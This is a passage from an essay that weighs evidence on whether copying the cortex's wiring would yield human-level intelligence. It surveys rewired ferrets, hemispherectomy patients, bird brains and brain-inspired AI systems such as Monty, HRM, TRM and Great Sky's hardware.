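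Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the rewired auditory cortex of the ferrets after they had grown up. In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons with similar preferences sit together, and all the preferred angles meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex developed the same kind of map, and its cells were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex. The researchers also injected a tracer into one spot to see which nearby cells sent connections there.

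| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | No response to visual patterns | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Clusters of cells connected to one spot | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Regularity of the clusters | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |

The samples are small, with four rewired animals in the first row. But the second row is important because it means visual activity had changed the topology inside the auditory cortex. Copying the wiring of an adult's auditory cortex therefore means partly copying the result of years of hearing.

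The larger map in auditory cortex also changed. It normally represents sound frequency, which varies along one dimension. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that in rewired ferrets the map represented the two-dimensional visual field instead.

To find out whether the animals could use this map, Sarah Pallas and Laurie von Melchner of Sur's laboratory helped run a test on ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The ferrets learned to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when they saw a light that reached the normal hemisphere. The researchers then showed them a light that reached only the rewired one. The ferrets went the way they had learned for light. If activity in auditory cortex always seemed like sound, they should have gone the other way. They could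 also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* that destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the ferrets' ability to detect the light but not their ability to detect sounds. Damage to the usual visual relay had little effect. These results show that the ferrets were using the auditory cortex to detect the light.

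Makin and Krakauer nonetheless doubt that the ferrets' rewired auditory cortex had acquired a new kind of computation. The primary sensory areas already share a similar basic circuit, and detecting a light may need nothing more. Telling wide stripes from narrow ones is harder, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the new map of angles. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to prefrontal cortex, which lacks some features of the sensory areas.

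Either a common learning process built a visual circuit in the ferret's auditory cortex, or learning adapted a common circuit that was already there. Both interpretations favour copying the species plan over copying an adult's exact connections. But the ferret's own learning rules were at work throughout, so the experiment can't show how well those rules would work in a different layout.

The cortex's flexibility also had limits. Sur told MIT News that the environment does not "write on a blank slate", and that the rewired cortex was less neatly organised than visual cortex (*MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*). Later research in Pallas's laboratory found that the rewired area became worse at processing sound, according to Georgia State University.

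Some of the order also came from molecules that were in the auditory pathway before the visual fibres arrived. Ellsworth (2004), in *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity*, did similar surgery on mice and found that a chemical gradient in the auditory thalamus guided how the arriving fibres were arranged. In mice without two of the molecules responsible for the gradient, some of the fibres spread over a wider area.

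Ellsworth also found an effect of the wiring between regions. Normal mice learn to fear a sound faster than a light when either is paired with something unpleasant, possibly because the auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, which is important for fear. When visual signals went through the auditory thalamus, mice learned to fear a light faster. If that explanation is right, an inherited route acted as an inductive bias by making one kind of learning easier.

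### People with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one cerebral hemisphere (a hemispherectomy) or disconnecting it and leaving most of it in place (a hemispherotomy). The patient loses the use of about half the cortex, along with every connection between the halves.

In 2019 a group led by Dorit Kliemann published brain scans of six adults who had undergone such surgery, and compared them with scans of 1,482 other people. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. Connectivity between regions of the same network was as strong in the patients' remaining hemisphere as in other people's, but connectivity between different networks was markedly higher in almost all the patients.

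In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) studied social abilities in four adults, three missing most of the right hemisphere and one missing most of the left. Their general cognitive abilities were remarkably intact. Their social and emotional scores varied, but none was consistently impaired. While they watched a short film, the networks involved in thinking about other people's minds and bodily feelings worked much as usual.

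The pattern may not depend on losing the hemisphere in childhood. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgery that followed a massive stroke. He had stronger coupling between all seven of the networks they examined than 20 healthy people did. One case can't establish how common this is, and nobody knows whether the extra coupling helped him recover or was only a consequence of the damage.

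Studies of these people make outcomes look better than they usually are, because researchers tend to recruit patients who are well enough to do the tests and lie still in a scanner. Losing a hemisphere usually weakens the opposite side of the body, especially the hand, and removes half of the visual field. Outcomes after strokes around the time of birth are often poor, as Makin and Krakauer point out, and most of the children have lifelong disabilities.

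Language is a partial exception. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere, which usually dominates language, develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer also describe a person born without a left temporal lobe whose language moved entirely to the right hemisphere. But the right hemisphere contributes to language in healthy people too, and damage to either side can impair language development. The right hemisphere therefore already had similar areas and connections. Adults with severe language loss after a left-sided stroke recover much less.

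The abilities of people with one hemisphere are only weak evidence against the necessity claim, because their remaining cortex is still human, with six layers, nearly a full set of areas, and working connections to the rest of the brain.

The disconnected hemisphere may be better evidence about whether wiring is sufficient for human-level intelligence. After a hemispherotomy it still has a blood supply and much of its internal wiring, including synaptic strengths from years of experience, but has lost most of its links to the senses, the muscles and the other hemisphere. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that the isolated hemisphere can keep the coordinated activity of the default-mode network, a set of regions usually active when people rest or let their minds wander. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues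 (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, nonetheless inferred from scans that the isolated hemisphere was less conscious than the connected one.

Nobody can ask an isolated hemisphere what it is thinking, and epilepsy had usually damaged it before the surgery. Still, a simulated cortex that produced realistic resting networks might be as incapable of doing anything as one of these hemispheres. A builder would also need to supply the connections that carry information in and out, and probably the deeper structures that keep the cortex awake.

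### Crows and parrots

Birds are a better test of whether intelligence needs a cortex-like design. They last shared an ancestor with mammals about 320 million years ago, and they have no six-layered neocortex. Much of a bird's forebrain looks like clusters of neurons, so early anatomists assumed that most bird behaviour was reflexive.

Crows make tools, ravens plan ahead, and an African grey parrot called Alex learned to count and identify objects. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports how young ravens did on a test battery adapted from one designed for primates. By four months, they did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans in tasks involving quantities, causes, communication and learning from others. Similar scores on an adapted battery don't guarantee that ravens and apes solve the problems in the same way, but the ravens' results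 are hard to dismiss as reflexes.

Neuron counts may help explain how such small brains do it. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted a sample, a method called isotropic fractionation. According to *Bird brains*, parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

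Birds also have more of these neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same counts to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, songbirds have 0.98, and mammals have only 0.26. (The usual human counts give 0.23.)

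The number of neurons in the pallium seems to matter for behaviour. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons were more innovative. A correlation across species can't show that the neurons caused the innovation, but it suggests that a builder should consider the number of units as well as their wiring.

### The same circuit without the layers

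Birds may be intelligent because a very different topology works as well as a cortex, or because they have much the same circuit as a cortex, arranged in a way that anatomists failed to recognise.

Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence for the second in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*. They used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in pigeon brains, and injected tracers into pigeons and barn owls to see which cells connect. In the areas for sight, hearing and touch, fibres crossed at right angles, as they do in mammalian cortex. Some joined cells into column-like circuits, and others ran sideways through layer-like bands. The same circuit appeared across these areas and in both species.

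The pattern was largely missing elsewhere. The areas that combine information or control movement had a patchy arrangement of fibres pointing in different directions. One of them, the nidopallium caudolaterale, works much like a mammal's prefrontal cortex and is essential for planning and self-control, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. So the part of a bird's brain most like the human prefrontal cortex is among the parts whose fibres are arranged least like those of cortex. That seems to me too important to leave out when citing Stacho and colleagues as evidence that intelligence needs cortical wiring.

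This evidence isn't decisive, because the directions of fibres don't reveal every connection, and neither pigeons nor barn owls are the most intelligent birds. The pigeon's brain also resembles a mammal's at a coarser level. *Connectomes* describes a map of the fibre tracts between the pigeon's forebrain regions, which form closely connected groups and include highly connected hubs. The groups have similar functions to those in humans. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* that two of the pigeon's visual areas connect in both directions, with one direction dominant.

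Stacho and colleagues thought that these similarities probably came from a circuit that mammals and birds both inherited from their common ancestor and then modified. Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 instead support the view that the similarities evolved separately.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how a simple sensory circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. The circuit has three kinds of excitatory neuron. One receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers labelled cells at different times in chick embryos to find out when each kind forms.

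In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The chick circuit also grows from a part of the embryo's pallium that in mice mostly produces parts of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that adult chickens share most of their types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that their excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal region have diverged.

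Researchers still disagree about how to describe this. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Maria Tosches thinks the results vindicate the anatomist who argued for separate origins, while Onur Güntürkün thinks they fit better with the rival who emphasised the similar circuits. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first of the two studies, thinks both were right.

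If the circuits evolved separately in birds and mammals, that is stronger evidence that they are useful than shared inheritance would be. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest, based on a mathematical model, that similar demands shaped both. Tosches likewise thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. Some version of the necessity claim could then still hold, but the requirement would be a way of receiving, combining and sending out signals, rather than the cortex's layers or its particular cell types.

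An engineer could satisfy that version much more easily, perhaps without copying anything. It also does little to explain what makes an animal clever, since geckos have a similar three-part circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues warn that the three-part description oversimplifies the real connections. The bird circuit also includes neurons in a region called the mesopallium that have no direct developmental counterpart in the mouse circuit.

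Octopuses are even stronger evidence against the need for a cortex-like circuit. They solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from tanks with brains that look nothing like ours and evolved independently. Octopuses, crows and parrots show that much flexible intelligence is possible without a neocortex. But none of them does science, so the last step to human abilities may still require something that only the cortex provides.

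### Differences among people

If the details of cortical wiring determine intelligence, one might expect a map of a person's connections to predict their test scores. Researchers have tried to predict scores from two different measures of connectivity. Structural connectivity estimates the physical bundles of fibres between regions, usually from a diffusion scan. Functional connectivity, which Kliemann's group measured, is how closely the activity of different regions matches, so it describes the network's dynamics, not its topology. Two regions with no direct connection can have closely matched activity if both receive signals from a third.

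The stronger predictions come from functional connectivity. Julien Dubois and colleagues, in *A distributed brain network predicts general intelligence from resting-state human neuroimaging data* (2018), used an hour of scans from each of 884 young adults. They estimated general intelligence from several cognitive tests and adjusted for age, sex and brain volume. They tested their model on people whose scores they hadn't used to build it. Functional connectivity explained about 20% of the variation in general intelligence, and no single region or network was necessary for the prediction.

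The relationship is real but leaves 80% of the variation unexplained. On a scale like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces that error to 15 × √0.8, or about 13.4 points.

Leon Ooi, Jianzhong Chen and colleagues compared the types of scan directly in *Comparison of individualized behavioral predictions across anatomical, diffusion and functional connectivity MRI* (2022). In two large samples, one of children and one of young adults, functional connectivity predicted cognitive ability better than diffusion scans. The functional scans seemed to already contain much of the useful information in the diffusion scans.

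This is weak evidence against the view that topology matters most, because diffusion scans measure topology poorly. They can't show which neurons connect, and they often misidentify which regions do. A person's scores could depend heavily on connections that no current scanner can detect.

Even with a perfect scanner, these studies could reveal only the effects of differences between one human cortex and another, because everyone in them has a human cortex. Having two legs matters for running, but it explains almost none of the variation in speed among Olympic sprinters. Similarly, the layout that all healthy people share could be essential to intelligence without explaining any of the variation in their scores.

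The direction of causation is also uncertain. Schooling and practice change how people think and presumably how their brain regions work together, so someone's functional connectivity could be partly a result of their abilities.

### What else changes with the wiring

Natural brains also provide a simple argument that copying the cortex's wiring would not be sufficient. Mice have a six-layered cortex but do no science, and people had modern brains for a very long time before anyone did science. A supporter of copying can fairly reply that a mouse's cortex is not a human's. Mice differ from people in the number of neurons, the areas of the cortex and the connections between them, as well as in their cells, bodies and upbringing, so their failure to do science can't show which of these differences is responsible.

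Learning complicates every comparison in the same way. The ferrets' visual experience reshaped the wiring that the researchers wanted to study. People who lost a hemisphere often had years to relearn lost abilities. Birds' excitatory neurons differ from those of mammals and may follow different learning rules, so we can't say how clever a crow would be with its own wiring and a monkey's synapses.

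Artificial networks could help with that last problem. Researchers could give one network the wiring of a crow's pallium and another the wiring of a monkey's cortex, match them for size, and train both the same way. But that would require maps of individual neurons in both animals. The only bird map that *Connectomes* lists is of the pigeon, and it shows just the tracts between regions.

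## AI systems built on cortical designs

Engineers have already borrowed features of the cortex without maps of its individual neurons. Some have copied its supposed columns, and others its mix of slow and fast activity, its huge number of connections or its division into regions. None of the systems described here has the actual wiring of cortical neurons, so even a very successful one would not confirm that copying the wiring is enough to produce human-level intelligence. But such a system could still show whether a particular cortical feature is useful.

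### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty is open-source software from the Thousand Brains Project, a California non-profit built around Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex. In this theory, each cortical column learns complete models of objects, so the brain has many models of the same object, such as a mug. The project's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), sets out a plan to build AI and robots on the same principles. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of how well Monty works.

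The basic unit is a learning module, which stands in for one column. It gets its input from one sensor, which sees only a small patch of an object at a time. Software written by the engineers works out where the patch is, which way the surface faces, how it curves and what colour it is. The module then learns an object as follows:

1. The trainers tell Monty which object it is looking at and how the object is turned.
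2. The module sets up a reference frame, a set of three-dimensional coordinates attached to the object.
3. It stores what the sensor reports at the current location in that frame.
4. The sensor moves. The module converts the movement into the object's coordinates and adds it to the old location.
5. It stores the new report at the new location, and so on.

Leadholm and colleagues call the storing step Hebbian-like because it links a feature and a location that are active at the same time. The resemblance to the brain is loose, because a Hebbian synapse usually changes a little with each repetition, whereas Monty stores a new point all at once without changing the rest of its memory.

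To recognise an object, the module keeps thousands of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, an orientation and a location on the object, along with a score for the evidence in its favour. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates the location x in every hypothesis:

x ← x + R⁻¹v

Here R is the rotation that the hypothesis assigns to the object. Suppose the sensor moves 3 cm to the right. This brings it 3 cm closer to the mug's rim if the mug is lying on its side with its rim to the right, but no closer if the mug is upright. The two hypotheses therefore predict different sensations, and the module raises or lowers each one's score depending on what the sensor detects. A surface that faces the wrong way lowers a hypothesis's score, but the wrong colour doesn't, because Leadholm and colleagues wanted Monty to recognise objects mainly by shape.

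A patch of curved wall could belong to a mug or a soup can. To tell them apart, Monty can also move its sensor straight to the place where its two best hypotheses differ most, in this case the handle. In one test, this raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

Several modules can share their conclusions by voting. If one module has a hypothesis that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, it can use the distance between its sensor and a second module's sensor to calculate where on the mug the second sensor should be. It sends that location to the second module, which raises the score of any of its own hypotheses that nearly match. Mug hypotheses in two modules strengthen each other only if they also agree about where the mug is.

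### What Monty's scores depend on

Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations, then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions. They measured its orientation errors only when it had identified the object correctly.

| Test | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
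| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations and noise, with everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learned quickly. After seeing each object from one side, it named about half of them correctly, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images) trained on the same views. Random guessing would get 1.3% right. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million other images learned about as quickly as Monty but was worse at judging the objects' orientation. The researchers estimate that this transformer's training took 528 million times as many calculations as Monty's. When the systems had to learn the objects one at a time, the transformer forgot the earlier ones, while Monty mostly remembered them.

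These are good results, but the comparison favours Monty. Its engineers gave it the direction and curvature of each surface, while the transformer had to learn about surfaces from colour and depth images. Each object also appeared alone in a simulator. Since Monty stores each object in its own reference frame, it isn't very surprising that learning about a fork doesn't erase what it has stored about a mug. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty ended up with about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier model with reference frames resisted forgetting even though its memory couldn't grow.

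The results provide very little evidence about cortical topology. A learning module stores lists of points in space and contains no network of neurons. Monty can do the whole task with a single module, and so without any connections between columns. In the voting experiments, every module was connected to every other, which is quite unlike a cortex. Adding modules let Monty decide in fewer steps with about the same accuracy, but the researchers did not compare different patterns of connection.

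Leadholm and colleagues credit Monty's rapid learning to reference frames and local learning. They acknowledge that its way of tracking hypotheses resembles particle filters, which robots use to locate themselves on a map. A sceptic could reasonably say that Monty works because it uses a good robotics method, and that it would work equally well if cortical columns did not exist. This objection matters because the evidence for columns as units of computation is so mixed.

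### From mugs to mathematics

Leadholm and colleagues had tested Monty only on stationary objects. Goria (2026), an outside researcher, extended it to moving objects in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, using four boxes that look and feel identical but contain different hidden weights. The extended system tracks a box through the air and checks whether the motion fits each hypothesis about which box it is. It could identify a box after a few throws, more reliably than a version that kept the physics in a separate module. In another experiment, it discovered from the boxes' motion that they were different objects, even though they looked identical.

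Monty again relied heavily on what an engineer supplied. Goria gave it the standard equations for rigid bodies, so it had to infer only how each box's mass was distributed. A tracker also supplied the box's position throughout the throw. The gain over the separate module is still interesting because it came from a change in architecture that let motion affect Monty's hypotheses while it was still forming them, though nobody copied that change from a wiring diagram.

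The Thousand Brains Project posted videos in March and April 2026 about environments with several objects and using Monty for ultrasound. Language is further off. Members of the public asked about language and abstract thought in the question session of the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025).

Leadholm and colleagues argue that people first learn the structure of physical objects by moving their eyes and fingers, and only later use this knowledge as a basis for language. In their theory, the cortex uses reference frames to represent everything, including ideas about society and mathematics, so following an argument would be something like exploring an object by touch.

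In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) try to explain how the cortex might combine simple things into complicated ones, an ability they consider essential for language as well as vision. Their example is a cup with a logo on it. One region of the cortex recognises the logo while a higher region recognises the cup. As the eyes move, connections between the regions link each place on the logo to a place on the cup. Because the links are local, the same method can handle a logo that bends in the middle. The thalamus calculates how the logo is turned relative to the cup.

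This part of the theory makes much more use of the brain's wiring than the current Monty does. It assigns specific functions to specific long-range connections and predicts where some of them should end. But in their August 2026 revision of the paper, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested in a computer model how such combined objects are learned.

Even if the method works for cups, it will be hard to extend to ideas. A sensor can measure how far it has moved across a cup, but for an argument about taxation, someone has to define what movement and direction mean. Monty's engineers have so far provided its coordinates, whereas a general intelligence would have to find suitable ones itself.

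### A slow module and a fast one

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, borrows something else from the cortex. Some areas of the brain respond to events from moment to moment, while others, higher in the processing hierarchy, change more slowly. HRM has two modules to match. A fast module works on the details of a problem for several steps, and then a slow module updates the overall plan once:

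fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), repeated several times

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), once

The cycle then starts again with the new plan. Nearly everything else in HRM came from ordinary AI. Both modules are made of transformer layers, and the system learns by a form of gradient descent.

The results attracted a lot of attention because HRM is tiny, with only 27 million adjustable numbers. It was trained on only about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard sudokus and found the best route through 74.5% of large mazes, while the language models that Wang and colleagues tested solved no puzzles of either kind. HRM also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger model, scored 34.5%. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the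 other.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to real brains. After training, the activity of the slow module had about three times as many dimensions as that of the fast one. They reported a similar pattern in the mouse cortex, where activity in higher areas has more dimensions than activity in lower ones, and described the resemblance as a correlation. It is less impressive because the two-module design did not turn out to be the reason for HRM's scores.

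In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that HRM scored 32% on unpublished puzzles. Its researchers then replaced HRM's two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.

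Much more of the performance came from what the researchers call the outer loop, in which the model feeds its result back in to improve it. Training with this loop made a large difference, as did training on altered copies of the puzzles, such as rotated or recoloured ones. HRM also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would later solve. When the researchers trained it on those puzzles alone, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its skill therefore came from practising on the test's examples, and comparatively little from general knowledge about puzzles.

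Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal went further, in *Less is More* (2025). The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers and at most 7 million adjustable numbers. It still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without biology, as the current answer and the working. The same network updates both.

TRM did better than HRM on every puzzle. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on the hard sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one thing at a time to see what mattered for the sudokus:

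| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.4% |
| Two networks, as in HRM, instead of one | 82.4% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |

Keeping two states helped, so Wang and colleagues were partly right about the design. Giving each state its own network, which is more like the brain, made performance slightly worse. On these puzzles, the training method mattered more than the network's arrangement. By far the largest drop in performance came from the shortcut, which adjusts the weights using only the last step of the calculation instead of tracing errors back through the whole cycle.

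General-purpose AI models have since overtaken HRM and TRM on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5% and TRM about 8%, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version of the benchmark, made of interactive games, in March 2026. HRM and TRM are still remarkable for their size, but neither can hold a conversation or write a program. The general-purpose models' results show that high scores on the first two versions don't require a design taken from the cortex.

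### Building the connections in hardware

Great Sky is trying to copy the cortex's connectivity in hardware. Jeff Shainline founded the company with other researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST described the original project as a way to match the complexity, connectivity and scale of the human brain. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) proposed that one silicon wafer should serve as a region of cortex. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization for Superconducting Optoelectronic Intelligence* proposed a "chip-scale cortex".

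Great Sky wants to send signals to thousands of destinations, which electrical wires do badly because each extra wire adds resistance and stores charge, slowing the signal. Chips therefore usually send messages through shared lines, where they may have to queue. In Great Sky's design, each artificial neuron has its own light source, and tiny channels carry the light to its synapses. A detector at each synapse can respond to a single photon. Superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero, add up the signals and store the weights.

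The case for so many connections comes from graph theory. Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, argues that an intelligent system has to combine information from all its parts quickly, so a signal should be able to get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. In a random network of N neurons, the number of connections each neuron needs for an average path of L steps is approximately:

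k = exp( (ln N − 0.577) / L + 0.5 )

For an average path of two steps, the formula gives:

| Neurons in the network | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 390 |
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 100 million | 12,000 |
| 16 billion, as in the human cortex | 156,000 |

Shainline (2020), in *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, points out that the third row is close to the human hippocampus, which has nearly 100 million neurons with 10,000 or more connections each. But the last row doesn't fit the cortex, where neurons have roughly 10,000 synapses each, not 156,000. With 10,000 random connections per neuron, the formula gives an average path of about 2.6 steps, and the real average is probably longer because so many cortical connections are local. Human intelligence evidently doesn't need an average path of two steps across the whole cortex.

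The formula is a good argument for hardware that can make thousands of connections per neuron, but not for the cortex's topology. The formula describes a random network, and random wiring gives the shortest paths for a given number of connections. Shainline notes that brains combine short paths with many local clusters, but Watts–Strogatz networks also have both properties.

### Three wafers and a long road map

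In the year to May 2026, the company sent three wafer designs for manufacture, according to *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline, 2026). The first classified small images at up to 10 million frames per second. The second recognised more than a million spoken words per minute. The third was a reprogrammable chip with 1,008 configurable parameters.

Shainline hopes to reach about 100 million parameters in roughly three years by joining many chips, about a 100,000-fold increase. After that, a 300-millimetre wafer might hold 40 billion parameters. The human neocortex has several thousand times that many synapses. The speeds of the early chips are measurements, but the cost and abilities of the large systems are forecasts and deserve much less weight.

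Low efficiency and the need for extreme cooling are old, well-known difficulties. In 2020 the light sources and detectors in an early test had an efficiency of 5 in 10 million, and Shainline wanted it to be 2,000 times higher, or 1 in 1,000, for large systems. People doubt that it's practical to keep a computer so cold. Shainline replies that refrigerators for a system with 10 trillion parameters already exist and would make up about 20% of its equipment cost, or $6 million.

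The company has since found a manufacturing partner, the semiconductor research centre imec. On 1 December 2026, Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* announced that imec had invested in Great Sky and would help it develop proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting and conventional circuits. Great Sky had also recently demonstrated its technology on data from a fusion reactor.

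The hardware doesn't determine how a large system would learn. Shainline says that engineers can program the weights directly, as in supervised learning, where a system trains on examples with known answers. Alternatively, activity in the network can change the weights by rules more like the brain's. In 2018 Shainline thought that very large systems would need to learn without labelled examples. Since the hardware allows different learning rules, building it won't show which one produces intelligence.

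Great Sky's *Intelligence requires its own hardware* makes the stronger claim that digital emulation of neurons and synapses "isn't enough" and that chips must physically carry out the operations of both. That may well be right about speed and cost, but it is much less convincing as a claim about what a machine could think, since a digital computer can calculate what such a circuit would do to any useful precision, only more slowly. Great Sky also expects its hardware to run language models at one three-hundredth of today's cost. If it can, the hardware isn't tied to the cortex's wiring either.

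### Copying the map of regions

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit founded in 2015 and led by Hiroshi Yamakawa, copies the brain at a much coarser level. Its central hypothesis is that the brain gets its abilities by combining modules, each of which engineers could replace with a machine-learning program. The initiative expects that connecting these programs the way the brain's regions are connected would produce human-like general intelligence.

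Yamakawa's *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) explains how to design an AI system based on the brain's anatomy. Researchers first collect anatomical evidence about which regions send signals to which. They then propose a job for each region that fits those connections and would let the regions perform some task together. Programmers then write a module for each job. The plan covers the whole brain, including the hippocampus and basal ganglia, so it doesn't assume that a cortex is enough.

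This is a sensible way to organise a big project, because the anatomy rules out most possible designs and different teams can work on different modules. But several quite different ways of assigning jobs to regions may fit the same map. If a system succeeds, most of its intelligence could easily come from the people who assigned the jobs and chose the learning algorithms.

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), is an older and more complete example. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons in modules that correspond to visual areas, prefrontal cortex, motor areas and the basal ganglia. It takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Without any change to its design, it can switch among eight tasks, such as remembering a list, counting and completing a pattern, which was an impressive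 range for 2012. However, Eliasmith and colleagues built in much of this skill by deciding what each group of neurons should compute and then solving for connection weights that would produce that computation.

*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with large language models* (Webb, Mondal and Momennejad, 2025) describes a system that divides planning among several modules, each a language model with its own instructions. The modules do jobs that neuroscientists have linked to parts of the frontal lobe. An actor proposes moves, a job linked to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and a monitor checks whether they break the rules, a job linked to the anterior cingulate cortex. Other modules split the problem into smaller goals, predict the result of a move and judge how good that result is.

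The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPT-4 alone solved 11% of the three-disc problems, and the modular system built from GPT-4 solved 74%. Removing the monitor, which checks moves against the rules, reduced performance the most, mainly because the system then made illegal moves. Dividing up the work clearly helped, but a programmer might think of checking each move without knowing about the anterior cingulate cortex. All the modules also relied on a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

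### Whether anyone tested the arrangement

The published comparisons are much less strict than the rewiring controls that researchers have used with fly connectomes.

| System | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | Different numbers of voting modules | More modules needed fewer steps |
| HRM | An ordinary transformer in place of the two-speed design | Within about 5 points |
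| TRM | Two networks in place of one | 5 points worse |
| Modular planner | The same system without particular modules | Worse, especially without the monitor |

There seems to be no published test of Great Sky, Spaun or the whole brain architecture approach that kept the same parts but changed the connections between them. So nobody has shown that any gain in these systems comes from cortical topology.

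That is at most weak evidence that the topology is useless, because these systems copied so little of it. HRM has two modules, and the planner has only a handful. With so few parts, a proper test would take few resources. Researchers could keep the planner's modules, instructions and allowed number of language model calls the same, change only the routes that messages take between modules, and see whether the version that follows the brain still solves the most puzzles.

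## Where scientific insight comes from

Every AI system built on a cortical design has worked on a problem that people chose for it, such as naming a mug, finishing a sudoku or moving a tower of discs. Scientists have to find their own problems. Critics of copying the cortex suspect that a copy couldn't find problems, or come up with the new ideas needed to solve them, even if it learned as well as a person. Judging that objection requires some idea of how people make discoveries. At a minimum, they choose a problem, propose an explanation, test it, criticise it and persuade others to accept it.

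### A year of laboratory meetings

Scientists often can't remember how they reached an idea, so the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded them while they were still thinking. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. Many new ideas came up at the weekly meetings, where one member presented recent results and everyone else asked questions. Dunbar taped the meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after.

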